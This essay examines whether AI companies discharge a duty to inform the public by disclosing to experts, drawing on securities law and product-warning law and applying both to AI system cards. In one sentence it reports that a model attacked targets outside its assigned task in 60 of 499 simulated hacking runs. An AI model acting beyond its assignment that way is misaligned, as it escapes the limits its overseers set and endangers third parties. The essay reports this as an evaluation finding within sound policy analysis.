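# Whether AI companies can meet their duty to inform the public by informing experts

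## What AI companies disclose, to whom, and the duty at issue

A system card is the report that an AI company publishes with a new model. It describes what the model can do, the tests the company ran, the risks it found and the safeguards it added. OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers began publishing system cards voluntarily, and California law now requires large developers to publish much of the same information. System cards are long and technical, and few members of the public read them. This raises the legal and ethical question of whether a company that owes the public information about a danger can meet that duty by informing experts. An intermediary is an expert who reads a disclosure and passes on its substance, or acts on it, for people who do not read it.

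### One system card

OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September with the most capable model it had broadly released. Including appendices added later that month, the card runs to nearly 250,000 characters, or roughly 40,000 words. It opens with a seven-point safety overview. Later sections cover training data, OpenAI's own use of the model, harmful requests, attempts to trick the model into breaking its rules, health advice, factual errors, and alignment (roughly, whether the model keeps to the limits people set for it). Another large part covers dangerous capabilities in biology, chemistry, cyberattack and AI research. By the end of September, OpenAI had logged six amendments, including corrected health scores and a fuller account of what its alignment tests cannot establish.

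In the biology part, OpenAI reports that Astra scored "63.33% (refusal-adjusted score: 90.00%)" on a test with a threshold of 80%. A lay reader cannot tell from this whether the model passed or whether passing would be good news.

The test consists of 60 multiple-choice questions that OpenAI wrote with Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy. They cover laboratory know-how that people learn at the bench and seldom write down, across five stages of creating a biological threat. The 80% line comes from the experts' most common answers. Astra scored 63.33%, or 38 right answers. OpenAI trains its models to refuse dangerous questions, though, and a refusal earns no marks even when the model could have answered correctly. OpenAI therefore scored the test again, counting every refusal or deliberately incomplete answer as correct, which gives 54 out of 60, or 90%. The lower score measures how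 often the model gives the right answer when asked, while the higher score is an upper limit on how often it could do so if somebody found a way around the refusals.

A reader used to such tests can infer more from the two scores. They differ by sixteen questions, so Astra presumably answered the other 44 in full and got 38 of them right, about 86%. If it had done as well on the sixteen, it would have passed the threshold without generous counting, though the questions it refused may have been harder. OpenAI suspects that the test has become too easy to be very informative. Astra passed the thresholds on three of four tests of this kind, and as a precaution OpenAI treats its biological and chemical capability as "High", one level below "Critical".

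The seven points in the safety overview include a good deal about cyberattacks, but none concerns biology. OpenAI also put the overview online separately, and someone who read only that would learn nothing about pathogens.

Anthropic's reports pose the same difficulty. In the executive summary of its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic reports that the model has "CB-1" capabilities (help with known chemical or biological weapons) but not "CB-2" capabilities (help with new ones). It also reports no "sustained AI-attributable 2× acceleration" in its own development work, meaning that AI has not lastingly doubled the company's pace. The launch page, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), has a much plainer paragraph on safety, which gives good scores and notes that Anthropic's alignment testing, though broader than before, "still has limits". The page refers readers to the card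 for details.

### What the law requires, and who receives it

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the main American statute on these documents. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the enacted text, it covers developers of models that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. It places its heaviest duties on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million, which must publish a framework explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars of damage. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or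 escaping control.

With each new model, the company must also publish a transparency report that includes summaries of the risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A system card, which began as a voluntary practice, satisfies this requirement if it contains the same information.

Other information goes only to the state. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. Internal use matters because companies run powerful models internally before anyone outside can try them. The office must restrict access to staff with a specific need to know, and the summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. The company must, however, explain to the public how it manages these risks,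 in its published framework.

Reports of critical safety incidents are also exempt from the public records law. A developer has 15 days to file one, but must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if it finds an imminent risk of death or serious injury. From January 2027 the office must give the legislature and the governor a yearly report of anonymised, aggregated information about incidents, which does not cover the internal-use summaries. Companies may choose to disclose more. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), a separate public document with redactions, includes a long assessment of the harm that misaligned models could do from inside the company.

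In the European Union, the regulator receives a fuller report than the public does. The AI Act's duties for providers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. Providers of the most capable models can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed and Meta has declined to sign. A signatory sends the Commission's AI Office a model report with its risk analysis, test results and reasons for considering the remaining risk acceptable. It must publish a summary only as far as this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and it may first remove sensitive commercial information.

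New York's RAISE Act does not take effect until 1 January 2027. As amended, it closely follows California's model, requiring large developers to publish frameworks. But they must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred, which is less time than California allows.

California's legislature wrote that mandatory reporting should provide "the government and the public with timely and accurate information". But the rule for public documents is that a company must publish them "clearly and conspicuously" on its website, which it can do even if no lay reader understands them.

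### The duty and what discharges it

The duty at issue is moral and does not depend on any of these statutes. A company that releases a model capable of helping somebody make a pathogen exposes people to a risk, including people who have never used the model and never agreed to the risk. If they know about it, they might avoid the product, take precautions, complain, or vote for stricter rules. But the company ran the tests and holds the logs, and outsiders cannot reproduce most of that evidence. This gap between what a company knows about a risk it creates and what the people exposed to it can know is an epistemic asymmetry. The claim is that the company therefore owes those people its knowledge.

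An AI company has a duty to inform the public because it both creates a risk and knows more about it than the public does. Neither condition is enough alone. A driver imposes a risk on pedestrians, but they know about as much as the driver does about what cars do to people. A university laboratory may know far more than the public about a danger that somebody else created, and it may do well to speak up, but it did not impose that danger on anyone.

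Publishing the evidence is worthwhile because it gives people access to it, but most of them still cannot interpret it, as Astra's two scores show. The case for informing experts is largely a response to this problem.

Companies should also keep some information private. During testing, Astra found unknown flaws in a widely used browser and an operating system, and OpenAI did not name either because some systems might remain unpatched. A duty that exists for the sake of people at risk can hardly require a disclosure that would put them in more danger. Trade secrets are a harder case. SB 53 permits redactions to protect both trade secrets and public safety, but commercial secrecy serves the company, and it is less clear why people exposed to the risk should accept it as a reason for not being told.

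Discharging a duty means doing what it requires, so that the person to whom it is owed has no further claim under it. For example, a borrower discharges a debt by paying the lender or an agent whom the lender has authorised to collect. If the borrower instead gives the money to a reliable stranger who promises to deliver it, the lender can still demand payment until the money arrives. Much of the argument about experts is about whether they resemble the agent or the stranger.

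Complying with a statute is separate from meeting a moral duty to inform people. A company could publish every summary SB 53 calls for, accurately and on time, and leave the people at risk uninformed. Those people might still have a claim to be told. Conversely, a company that explained a danger to everyone in plain language but published its reasons for changing its framework a week late would have broken the law without obviously wronging the people it had informed. Civil penalties under SB 53 are a matter for the attorney general, according to an overview by Brookings, a Washington think tank, whereas a moral claim to be informed belongs to the person exposed to the danger.

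### The intermediaries

Some intermediaries help write the disclosure. Companies arrange for outside evaluators to test a model before release, sometimes for a fee. METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, examined Claude Opus 5.5 under an unpaid agreement, with 10 business days of access. It asked whether AI was dramatically speeding up Anthropic's own research. In the system card, which includes METR's summary, Anthropic describes external testing as consistent with its own finding on this point. A hurried reader might overestimate this support, since METR did not set out to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies.

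Safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, do similar work with public authority. The UK AI Security Institute put Astra through simulated hacking exercises to see whether it would attack targets outside its assignment. OpenAI reports in the card that Astra did so in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. An institute can pass such findings to ministers as well as to the company.

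Academics and other independent researchers usually work from the published text and check whether the evidence supports the conclusion. MCNAIR did this for Anthropic's judgement that Claude Mythos 5.1 fell short of the CB-2 level. MCNAIR found that the judgement rests mostly on exercises in which people asked the model for help and it failed to offer good strategic judgement, expert-level ideas or reliable technical guidance. The review is useful to other specialists, but a lay reader would need someone to explain it as well as the original text.

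Non-governmental watchdogs compare a company's documents and conduct with its promises or with the law. SB 53 gives them more to check, because it requires a large developer to comply with the framework it publishes and prohibits materially false or misleading statements about its compliance. A watchdog that finds a mismatch can publicise it or report it to the attorney general.

Journalists reach the most people and have the least room for detail. *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* (Franzen, 2026), published the day the model came out, relayed Anthropic's report that it did better than its recent predecessors on nearly every measure in an automated audit of about 2,000 scenarios. The headline was about performance and price. Specialist newsletters have far fewer readers but can go into much more detail. In *Claude Opus 5*, Zvi Mowshowitz, writing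 as thezvi, reviewed an earlier card section by section and objected that the tests of autonomy had become too easy, which left Anthropic "going on vibes".

Regulators can act on a disclosure directly, by investigating a company or seeking penalties. They also receive documents that none of the other recipients see, so they may be unable to tell the public what they have learned.

People disagree about whether informing any of these readers can count as informing the public. One view, drawn from securities law, is that a company meets its duty by giving the full facts to capable professionals, because people who read nothing still benefit through the market price and professional advice. A second view, supported by the law of product warnings, is that a company may inform people through an intermediary only if it can reasonably rely on that intermediary to understand the danger and warn them.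 A third view is that the company owes the duty to each person at risk, so informing somebody else does not meet it, however much good that does.

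## The case for relying on experts, from securities law

A company that sells shares to the public knows far more about its business than the buyers do. Since the Securities Act of 1933, American law has required these companies to disclose much of what they know in a registration statement filed with the federal government. Buyers get a shorter version called a prospectus. Few individual investors read either document, so lawyers who defend the system have had to explain how it could protect people who don't read the disclosures. Their explanation is the best argument an AI company has for writing system cards that only specialists can follow.

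William O. Douglas, a Yale law professor who later chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and sat on the Supreme Court, gave the explanation in *Protecting the Investor* (1934), when the Act was nine months old. He conceded that the people who most needed guidance would get little from balance sheets and contracts, because some lacked the training to use them and others cared only about a quick profit. But he argued that any security with a broad market would attract experts with the time, money and ability to work through the filing. Their judgment would affect the market price, and investors could also go to them for advice.

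The price reaches everyone who trades, including people who have never heard of the experts, even if the experts care only about their own profits. Advice, by contrast, reaches only the people who look for it, and its value is limited by the adviser's competence and loyalty.

Douglas also expected the Act to do some good even if no lay person read the disclosures. Nobody would attempt frauds that would fail if made public, and the threat of lawsuits would make companies and their bankers more careful about what they claimed.

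Even so, Douglas thought the Act fell far short of its purpose. It required disclosure only when a company issued a security, and he expected other news to outweigh the filing within months. (Congress began to require regular reports later that year.) He doubted that anyone could digest a full account of a large, complicated business, and he noted that the promoter of a dubious gold mine could register it easily and truthfully. He wanted industry and government to jointly control which securities companies could sell, and he called laws like the Securities Act "decidedly secondary" to that. Most of his article is therefore at odds with the view that informing experts is enough.

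### How a price protects someone who has read nothing

Later writers worked out the price route in much more detail. In *The Essential Role of Securities Regulation*, Goshen and Parchomovsky (2006) divide the experts' work into finding information, checking that it is true, and pricing it. Pricing means working out how the information affects the value of the share, then trading on any difference between that value and the market price, either directly or by advising others who trade. They call the people who do this work information traders, a group that includes professional investors and the analysts employed by banks and funds.

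Suppose a company has 10 million shares, which trade at $20. It reveals, deep in a filing, that it must pay $20 million, or $2 a share, to clean up a polluted site that nobody outside the company knew about. An analyst at a pension fund finds the passage, checks it against public records and concludes that the shares are now worth $18. Her fund sells, and so do other professionals who have read the filing. They keep selling at $19, because that is still more than the shares are worth, and stop when the price reaches about $18. The next morning a dentist who has read nothing buys 100 shares. She pays $1,800, which is what they are worth, instead of the $2,000 she would have paid the day before.

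An uninformed trader like the dentist gets a free ride because she benefits from a price that informed traders have already set. The law professors Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel made this idea central to their 1984 article "Mandatory Disclosure and the Protection of Investors". The free ride addresses the worry that the borrower's reliable stranger might never deliver the money. The analyst is a stranger to the dentist and owes her nothing, but she still benefits because the analyst's fund makes money by selling until the price is right.

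The dentist still does not know about the polluted site. She has lost nothing if she only wanted to avoid overpaying, but the fair price does not help her if she would have refused on principle to own shares in a polluter. The free ride also comes too late for somebody who bought at $20 the day before and has lost $2 a share.

In Goshen and Parchomovsky's model, professionals correct a price only when the profit covers their costs and the risk of being wrong. If those come to 50 cents a share in the example, they stop selling at $18.50, and the dentist still overpays by 50 cents. If they come to 10 cents, the price falls to $18.10. Mandatory disclosure lowers the cost of finding information, and penalties for fraud lower the cost of checking it. The ban on insider trading keeps executives from taking the profits that pay for the analysts' research. In this model, prices can never become perfect,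 because nobody would pay for research if there were no errors left to profit from.

Some of the cost falls on people like the dentist. Share dealers lose money when they trade with somebody better informed, and they recover it by widening the gap between their buying and selling prices. Everyone who trades pays that gap. But an uninformed investor who buys a broad portfolio and holds it does reasonably well. She sometimes buys a $100 share after professionals have pushed it up to $110, and sometimes after they have pushed it down to $90, but on average she earns the market return. Investors who trade on old news, believing it is fresh, lose to the professionals as a group in the long run, so they can do worse than an investor who knows nothing and simply holds.

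How quickly the price responds depends on the kind of fact. Gilson and Kraakman (1984), in *The Mechanisms of Market Efficiency*, distinguished four ways in which information gets into prices. Everyone may know it, as with the result of an election. A minority of professionals may know it and trade on it, as with the polluted site. Other traders may infer it from what informed people buy and sell. Or nobody may know it for certain, and the price may reflect many separate guesses whose errors partly cancel out. Their retrospective, *MOME in Hindsight* (2004), explains that the cost of information determines which of these applies. Information that costs less spreads more widely and affects the price more effectively.

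So the argument requires only that the people who understand a filing control enough money, not that every trader understand it. How closely real markets behave this way is an empirical question.

Goshen and Parchomovsky complicate any attempt to turn this into an account of duty, because they deny that securities regulation is meant to protect ordinary investors. "Securities regulation is not a consumer protection law," they write. In their view, its purpose is efficient markets, and it works by helping information traders, while ordinary investors benefit indirectly from cheaper and easier trading. This explains how people who read nothing can gain from disclosure, but it doesn't show that a company has met an obligation to them, since people can gain from things nobody owed them. Douglas is more useful on that point because he did write about protecting investors, though he was less confident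 that the protection worked.

### Cox's account of filtration

The share price is only part of what protects an uninformed buyer. James Cox, a law professor at Duke, describes the rest in *Premises for Reforming the Regulation of Securities Offerings* (2000). He starts with an oddity in the Securities Act. If a broker sells somebody a share over the telephone, the law requires the prospectus to arrive only with the confirmation of the sale or with the share itself. By then the buyer has already made her decision, so the law would be badly designed if it were meant to inform that decision.

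Cox thinks the design makes sense because disclosures reach lay investors through a "filtration process", in which professionals examine the company's filings and lay investors feel the effects. He says the "genius" of the system is that it can achieve its aims even though lay investors do not read the registration statement.

He also explains why the law has to require disclosure even when professionals do most of the reading. He argues that a market made up entirely of large institutions would not need mandatory disclosure, because the institutions could demand the information before they bought. Individuals lack this bargaining power, but mandatory disclosure gives them the same core information as the institutions, even if they never look at it.

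Filtration, as Cox describes it, has four main supports. The first is SEC review. When a company new to the market files a registration statement, SEC staff check whether it is complete. They have no shares to sell, so their assessment is more detached than that of the company or its bankers.

A waiting period then follows between the filing and the sale. It gives analysts and other professionals time to read and criticise the draft, and it gives investors who were keen when a broker first called time to change their minds. The bankers selling the shares also learn how much demand there is, which helps them set the price and the number of shares. This matters when a company first sells shares to the public, because there is no market price yet for anyone to rely on.

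The law also makes a company liable for any material falsehood in its registration statement, even if the company acted honestly. Its directors, its bankers and the accountants who certified its figures are liable too, unless they can show that they took proper care. This gives all of them a financial reason to check the document before anyone relies on it.

The last support is the duty that brokers owe their clients. A broker must have a reasonable basis for recommending a share and must reasonably believe that it suits the particular customer. The registration statement is often her main way to meet both requirements, and it allows her to compare one investment with another. A broker who passes on a material untruth that she could have discovered with reasonable care may be liable for it. Douglas argued that investors could get advice if they sought it, and Cox adds that brokers can be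 held legally responsible for giving bad advice.

Cox's account is a better model for AI than the price theory, because most of these supports would work without a share price. Officials could review a document about pathogens, and a company could have to pay damages for lying in it.

### What the courts have made of it

American courts can allow investors to sue over a false statement they never saw if it affected the price at which they traded. An investor must normally show that she relied on the statement. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), shareholders sued after selling their stock when the company Basic publicly denied that it was in merger talks. The Supreme Court held that courts may presume reliance. It reasoned that somebody who trades at the market price relies on the integrity of that price, which reflects most public information, including the false statement. The company can rebut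 the presumption by showing that its statement did not affect the price, or that the particular investor was not relying on the price. Only four justices supported this part of the ruling, but the Court declined to overturn it in *Halliburton Co. v. Erica P. John Fund, Inc.* (2014).

If a false statement can distort the price and so harm people who never read it, a true statement can presumably protect them by making the price more accurate. Easterbrook, by then a federal appeals judge, drew that conclusion in *Wielgos v. Commonwealth Edison Co.* (1989). His opinion is about as close as a court has come to saying that informing professionals is enough.

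Commonwealth Edison, an Illinois electric utility, sold three million shares on 5 December 1983 at $27.625 each. Stanley Wielgos bought 500. The company was building several nuclear reactors, and its registration statement incorporated 176 pages of other filings. The statement's estimates of the reactors' cost were a year old and too low. It also did not mention that the licence application for one reactor, Byron 1, was before a particular licensing board. On 13 January 1984 the board refused the licence outright, which it had never done before. The shares fell to $21.50 on the next trading day. Wielgos sued for the difference on behalf of everyone who had bought in the offering.

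Wielgos lost, because an SEC rule protects forecasts that a company makes in good faith and with a reasonable basis, and Easterbrook held that the cost estimates qualified. He added that the professionals had not been fooled, since analysts who followed utilities knew that the company raised its estimates every January, and the price Wielgos paid already reflected this. The company had also said that it needed the licence and did not have it, and the rules called for only a brief description. Wielgos conceded that he had not read the company's descriptions, and Easterbrook wrote that the descriptions in such filings are "almost useless to individual investors" and "require absorption by professional traders and investors".

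Easterbrook also thought that a document written for professionals should give them new information that only the company has. It need not explain how nuclear regulators work, because professionals can find that elsewhere. By this standard, the valuable part of a system card is the company's own test results, including the difficult ones. The card could leave out much of the general explanation, and its expert readers would lose nothing.

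The case also shows the limits of the protection. Wielgos paid a fair price, given what anyone knew on 5 December, and six weeks later he had lost more than a fifth of his money, though the shares recovered after the board's decision was reversed. That is tolerable for an investor, who takes a risk in the hope of a return and pays less for a share when the risk is greater. People whom an AI model exposes to a risk of disease have not chosen that risk in the hope of a return, and no market offers them a lower price because the danger is known.

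### Rules that still aim at the ordinary investor

An obvious objection is that securities law has never relied on experts alone. Since 1998 the SEC has required companies to write the cover, summary and risk factors of a prospectus in plain English, with short sentences and everyday words. It would have little reason to require this if only analysts mattered. A federal court in New York had already said in 1971 that a prospectus "should be intelligible to the average small investor", a view that Goshen and Parchomovsky quote but reject.

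The Supreme Court seemed to take the same view in *Securities & Exchange Commission v. Ralston Purina Co* (1953). Ralston Purina, which made animal feed, had sold nearly $2 million of its shares to employees without registering them. It argued that the sales were exempt from registration because they were private sales to "key employees", though it had offered the shares to about 500 of its 7,000 staff, and the buyers included an electrician, a clerical assistant and a foreman who loaded feed. Clark's opinion for the Court held that the offer was not exempt, because nothing showed that these employees themselves had access to the kind of information that a registration statement would contain.

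Cox replies by asking what the foreman would receive today if Ralston Purina registered the shares, as the Court required. As a large, established company, it could use a short form and would have to send him only one document, which would arrive with the confirmation of his purchase and describe the offering more than the company. He could look up the rest himself. Registration therefore benefits him through the process it sets off among professionals, even though he learns very little.

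Cox's account convincingly describes how the law now works, but it reinterprets the case. The Court was concerned with whether the foreman had access to information, whereas Cox is concerned with whether he is protected. Protection may be as good as access for somebody who wants only a fair price, but not for somebody who wants to decide for himself what risks to accept.

The plain-English rule is easier to reconcile with filtration. It covers the parts of a prospectus that an ordinary person might read and leaves the rest to specialists. A company can write for both audiences in one document. But the rule refutes the extreme version of the expert argument, that a company need only try to be understood by professionals. California's SB 53 has no comparable rule for AI companies.

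Cox makes an exception for companies that analysts do not follow closely, such as small companies and those selling shares to the public for the first time. He cites a study of 200 cases brought by the SEC between 1987 and 1997, in which most of the fraudulent reporting came from companies worth less than $100 million. To make up for the weaker expert attention, he would keep SEC review, wide distribution and strict liability for these companies, but he would not require that the prospectus reach every investor before the sale.

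The SEC applies the same thinking to Form S-3, the short registration form that Commonwealth Edison used. As Easterbrook noted, the form is for companies with a substantial following among analysts and professional investors. When Cox was writing, a company selling new shares qualified if outsiders held at least $75 million of its stock. The test is crude, but a company has to pass it before the SEC assumes that experts are paying attention. An AI company that relies on the same argument should be able to show that somebody competent is reading its system cards.

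### The argument applied to AI

California has come closest to adopting the expert argument in AI policy. After vetoing an earlier safety bill in September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom asked three academics and policy experts to lead a study of how the state should govern AI. The resulting study, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), came out three months before SB 53 became law.

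Bommasani and colleagues say that transparency rules should take account of who is best placed to use the information. They conclude that companies should often disclose to the public, because citizens, journalists, academics and civil society groups are often the first to notice that a technology is doing harm, and because governments have limited resources. They expect accountability to come "through the joint efforts of governments, media, civil society, and academic researchers", not through everyone reading the documents.

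The strongest form of the argument parallels Douglas's. Experts read a system card and some of them act on it. A regulator may investigate, or a legislature may tighten the rules, and everyone is safer as a result, including people who have never heard of the model. These actions take the place of the market price in Douglas's argument, since AI risk has no price. Other experts explain what they have found to anyone who wants to know, as advisers do for investors. Companies also behave better when they expect scrutiny. Bommasani and colleagues hope for a "race to the top", in which a company with poor safety practices stands out from its competitors and is more exposed to lawsuits.

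The argument is stronger for AI than for shares in one respect. An investor who understands a bad filing can decline to buy, but, as Bommasani and colleagues point out, individuals cannot meaningfully opt out of AI's effects on society once companies have deployed it widely. A person who read the whole Astra card and understood the biology results could do very little alone about the risk that a stranger will misuse the model, while governments can do much more. If the point of informing people is to reduce the danger to them, it may be better to inform those who can reduce it. But that person can still vote and complain, and she needs some idea of the danger to do either sensibly.

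Bommasani and colleagues also describe how expert knowledge can fail to protect the public. By the 1950s researchers had strong evidence that smoking caused lung cancer, but that knowledge did not get through to the public. Tobacco companies had confirmed the harm in their own research, but they paid for work that would make the science look unsettled. The first warning required on cigarette packets, in 1966, was a single line saying that smoking "may be hazardous". The oil industry kept information from experts as well. Exxon's scientists forecast global warming quite accurately while the company publicly stressed how uncertain it was. Bommasani and colleagues conclude from these cases that disclosure needs independent checking, and they describe transparency as necessary for accountability but often insufficient.

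The California team argues that informing experts is good policy, but does not claim that a company fulfills its duty to everyone else by doing so. To draw that conclusion from securities law, we would want AI disclosure to have supports like those Cox describes, and it currently has some of them.

Review before release is uneven. California doesn't require an official to check a transparency report before the model goes on sale. The European Commission's AI Office comes closer to the SEC's role. The UK AI Security Institute and METR test models by agreement with the companies.

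AI releases have no public waiting period either. OpenAI published the Astra card with the model, so outside readers could not criticise the card before people began using the model, and OpenAI corrected the card after the launch. Early access to Claude Opus 5.5 gave METR, one invited reader, some of the time that the securities waiting period gives the whole market.

Liability for misstatements is weaker for AI companies than for companies selling securities. Under the Securities Act, buyers can sue over misleading statements, and the bankers and accountants involved risk their own money. SB 53 leaves penalties to the state's attorney general, and nobody outside an AI company bears a similar financial risk for its system card.

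The duty that brokers owe their clients has no real equivalent in AI. Regulators have duties to the public as a whole. But if a newsletter writer misreads a model's biology score, or a reporter leaves it out to make room for the model's price, neither has a client whose interests the law requires them to consider.

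## The conditional view, from the law of product warnings

Sellers of dangerous products often have no contact with the people who end up handling them. A chemical company, for example, may deliver solvent to a factory and never meet the workers who clean parts in it. Most American courts hold that such a company can meet its duty to warn by informing an intermediary, such as the factory, if it shows that it had good reason to trust that intermediary. This is a stricter condition than in the securities argument, which relies on analysts to protect strangers even though they owe those strangers nothing. An asbestos supplier would need a better reason to leave the warning to someone else.

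### Webb v. Special Electric

The Supreme Court of California's *Webb v. Special Electric Company, Inc.* (2016) sets out the rule in detail. William Webb drove a truck and worked in the warehouse for a pipe dealer. Between 1969 and 1979 he handled Transite, an asbestos cement pipe that left a dusty residue. The pipe had no warning label, and nobody told him that the dust could cause cancer or that he should wear a respirator. In January 2011 he learned that he had mesothelioma, a fatal cancer caused by breathing asbestos fibres.

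Johns-Manville, the country's largest maker of asbestos products, had made the pipe. It bought some crocidolite, the most toxic kind of asbestos, through Special Electric, a broker that arranged shipments from a South African mine, took a commission and never handled the material. The pipe's recipe did not include crocidolite, but Johns-Manville mixed in scraps of its other products, which added traces of it. The supply chain between Special Electric and Webb included three companies, one of them his own employer.

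Webb and his wife sued. The jury assigned 49% of the fault to Johns-Manville, 18% to Special Electric and the rest to others. The trial judge then overturned the verdict against Special Electric, which had argued that it had no duty to warn such a knowledgeable buyer. The argument had some merit, because Johns-Manville had known about the hazards of asbestos since the 1930s, had its own research department and owned an asbestos mine in Quebec. It did not look to its suppliers for safety advice, and Webb's own expert knew of no American company that understood asbestos better.

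The Supreme Court nevertheless sided with Webb. It adopted the sophisticated intermediary doctrine, the rule that a supplier may meet its duty to warn users by reasonably relying on a knowledgeable buyer to warn them. The supplier has to prove two things:

1. It adequately warned the buyer, or it knew that the buyer was aware, or should have been aware, of the specific danger.
2. It actually relied on the buyer to warn the people who would later encounter the product, and this reliance was reasonable.

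The buyer's expertise may satisfy the first requirement, but not the second, because a company can know all about a danger and tell nobody.

The court described an earlier case about a manufacturer of ski bindings, which knew that its bindings might not release properly from certain untreated plastic boots. The manufacturer told a rental shop how to recognise and treat those boots, but did not warn individual skiers. A California appeals court ruled in 1990 that this was enough, because the manufacturer had no effective way to reach the skiers and the shop had its own legal duty to them.

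Special Electric had a much weaker case. Johns-Manville required warning labels on the bags, but a plant supervisor recalled that bags of crocidolite had none until the early 1980s. No evidence showed that Johns-Manville knew how much more dangerous crocidolite was than other asbestos, and at least one Special Electric salesman had told customers it was safer. At trial, Special Electric never tried to show that it relied on Johns-Manville to warn anybody. Even if it had, the jury could have found the reliance unreasonable, because a former employee testified that Johns-Manville had failed to warn its own workers before the mid-1970s.

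Two of the seven justices wanted a stricter rule. Chief Justice Cantil-Sakauye agreed that Special Electric should lose, but she objected to letting a supplier stay silent because its buyer *should* know about a danger. Johns-Manville, for instance, owned an asbestos mine, but the mine produced a less dangerous form of asbestos, so owning it was poor evidence that the company understood crocidolite. Warning a direct buyer takes very little effort, and if each company may assume that the next one already knows, a product can pass through the whole chain without a warning.

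### When reliance is reasonable

The California court took its test from the Restatement of Torts, a summary of American case law that judges often follow. In the second edition, published in 1965, comment n to section 388 covers suppliers of dangerous goods who give warnings through somebody else. The supplier's method must give "reasonable assurance" that the information will reach the people whose safety depends on it, but the comment sets no fixed formula for deciding whether it does. The third edition condenses the relevant considerations into three: how grave the risk is, how likely the intermediary is to pass on the warning, and how feasible and effective it would be to warn users directly.

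Gravity covers both the probability and the severity of harm. Under comment n, a supplier of something only slightly dangerous can usually assume that its buyer will pass on the warning. If the danger is very great, it may be unreasonable to leave the warning even to someone the supplier has good reason to think is careful. The supplier may then also have to label the product, if that is practicable and not too burdensome.

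The second factor depends on what the intermediary knows, how careful it has been, and whether it is willing and able to warn people. Its incentives matter too, since a manufacturer may keep quiet about an ingredient if a warning would hurt sales. A supplier has a stronger case if the intermediary has its own legal duty to warn, but the supplier cannot ignore facts suggesting that the warning will not reach people.

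In 1976, a federal appeals court applied comment n to a case that shows how an expert organisation can fail as an intermediary. Wayne Dougherty cleaned helicopter parts for Boeing by lowering them into 200-gallon tanks of hot trichloroethylene, a solvent. He died of cardiac arrest, and a consulting physician blamed the solvent. Judge Garth noted that the supplier's label called the vapour harmful and its data sheet listed nausea, drowsiness and behaviour like drunkenness, but neither mentioned death. Boeing had a 15-page safety sheet from the chemical manufacturers' association in its files that did mention death. But Boeing's safety manager testified that he understood the effects to be limited to nausea, dizziness and something like a narcotic effect. He acknowledged the risk of death only after lawyers showed him Boeing's own safety literature. The trial judge had ruled for the supplier,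 partly because Boeing knew the danger independently, but the appeals court held that a jury should decide.

Silica dust is a harder case for the idea that informing experts is enough. The Texas Supreme Court recounted in *U.S. Silica Co. v. Estate of Tompkins* (2005) that the blasting industry, health and safety professionals and government regulators had known for most of the twentieth century that blasting with flint was dangerous. Yet the workers breathing the dust "remained largely ignorant", and their employers were careless about protecting them.

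The Texas court made suppliers' duty to warn workers depend on whether their warnings could effectively reach the workers. The dissenters in *Humble Sand & Gravel, Inc. v. Gomez* (2004), the case that established this rule, thought it too generous to suppliers, because the court had accepted that a label on the bags would have cost almost nothing and would have saved the injured man. Schwartz, Behrens and Crouse (2006), in *Getting the Sand out of the Eyes of the Law*, argued instead that employers should bear the whole duty, because they had known of the risk for decades and were better placed to warn their staff. (Behrens later represented business groups supporting Special Electric.) Making employers pay may give them a reason to warn, but their seventy years of knowledge had done little to protect the workers in Texas.

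New York's courts have been stricter on this point. In *Rickicki v Borden Chem* (2018), decided by the Appellate Division, Fourth Department, two men had developed silicosis, a lung disease, after working at a factory that used silica. The suppliers produced evidence that the factory's owner, Dexter, fully understood the danger. The trial judge dismissed the case without a trial, but the appeals court reversed the decision and declined to treat Dexter's knowledge as a complete defence on these facts. The men had handled the bags of silica themselves, and printing a warning on the bags would have been little burden. Dexter's knowledge was only one piece of evidence on whether the suppliers had done enough, which a jury would normally weigh.

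Two judges dissented. They thought that Dexter knew as much as its suppliers and was in the best position to protect its staff, and they cited a Delaware court's finding that most states accept some version of the defence. The case therefore does not represent American law as a whole. Still, the point about the label on the bag is hard to dispute, because a company that can cheaply warn people itself has a poor excuse for leaving the job to somebody else.

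### Why doctors qualify

Courts trust doctors much more readily as intermediaries. Under the learned intermediary doctrine, a maker of prescription drugs normally meets its duty to warn patients by warning their doctors. In *Reyes v. Wyeth Laboratories*, Wisdom (1974) reasoned that prescription drugs are complex and their effects vary. A doctor understands the drug and knows the patient, so she can weigh the benefits against the dangers for that person.

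The doctor also chooses the treatment, and the patient cannot lawfully get the drug without a prescription. So anything the manufacturer tells her is available when someone decides whether to accept the risk. She owes her patient a duty of care, which generally includes discussing serious risks. If she says nothing about them, the patient may have a claim against her.

These features explain why the New York court would not extend the doctrine to Dexter. An employer may know a great deal about silica, but it buys silica because it needs it, whereas a doctor chooses a treatment after weighing what is best for the patient. Doctors also have a much closer relationship with their patients than the readers of a system card have with the public.

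### Clinics and advertisements

The exceptions to the doctrine show that courts care about what the intermediary actually does, regardless of its qualifications. In March 1963 Glynn Davis, aged 39, took an oral polio vaccine at a mass clinic in West Yellowstone, Montana. Within 30 days he had symptoms of polio, and he remained paralysed from the waist down. The vaccine contained live virus, and the US Surgeon General had reported six months earlier that it carried a risk for adults of less than one case per million doses.

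Wyeth, the manufacturer, had told the local medical society about this report and put extracts in the package of every 100-dose bottle. But West Yellowstone had no doctor, so a pharmacist ran the clinic, and he did not read the insert. Wyeth's salesman had helped organise the campaign, whose posters carried the slogan "KO Polio" and no mention of any risk.

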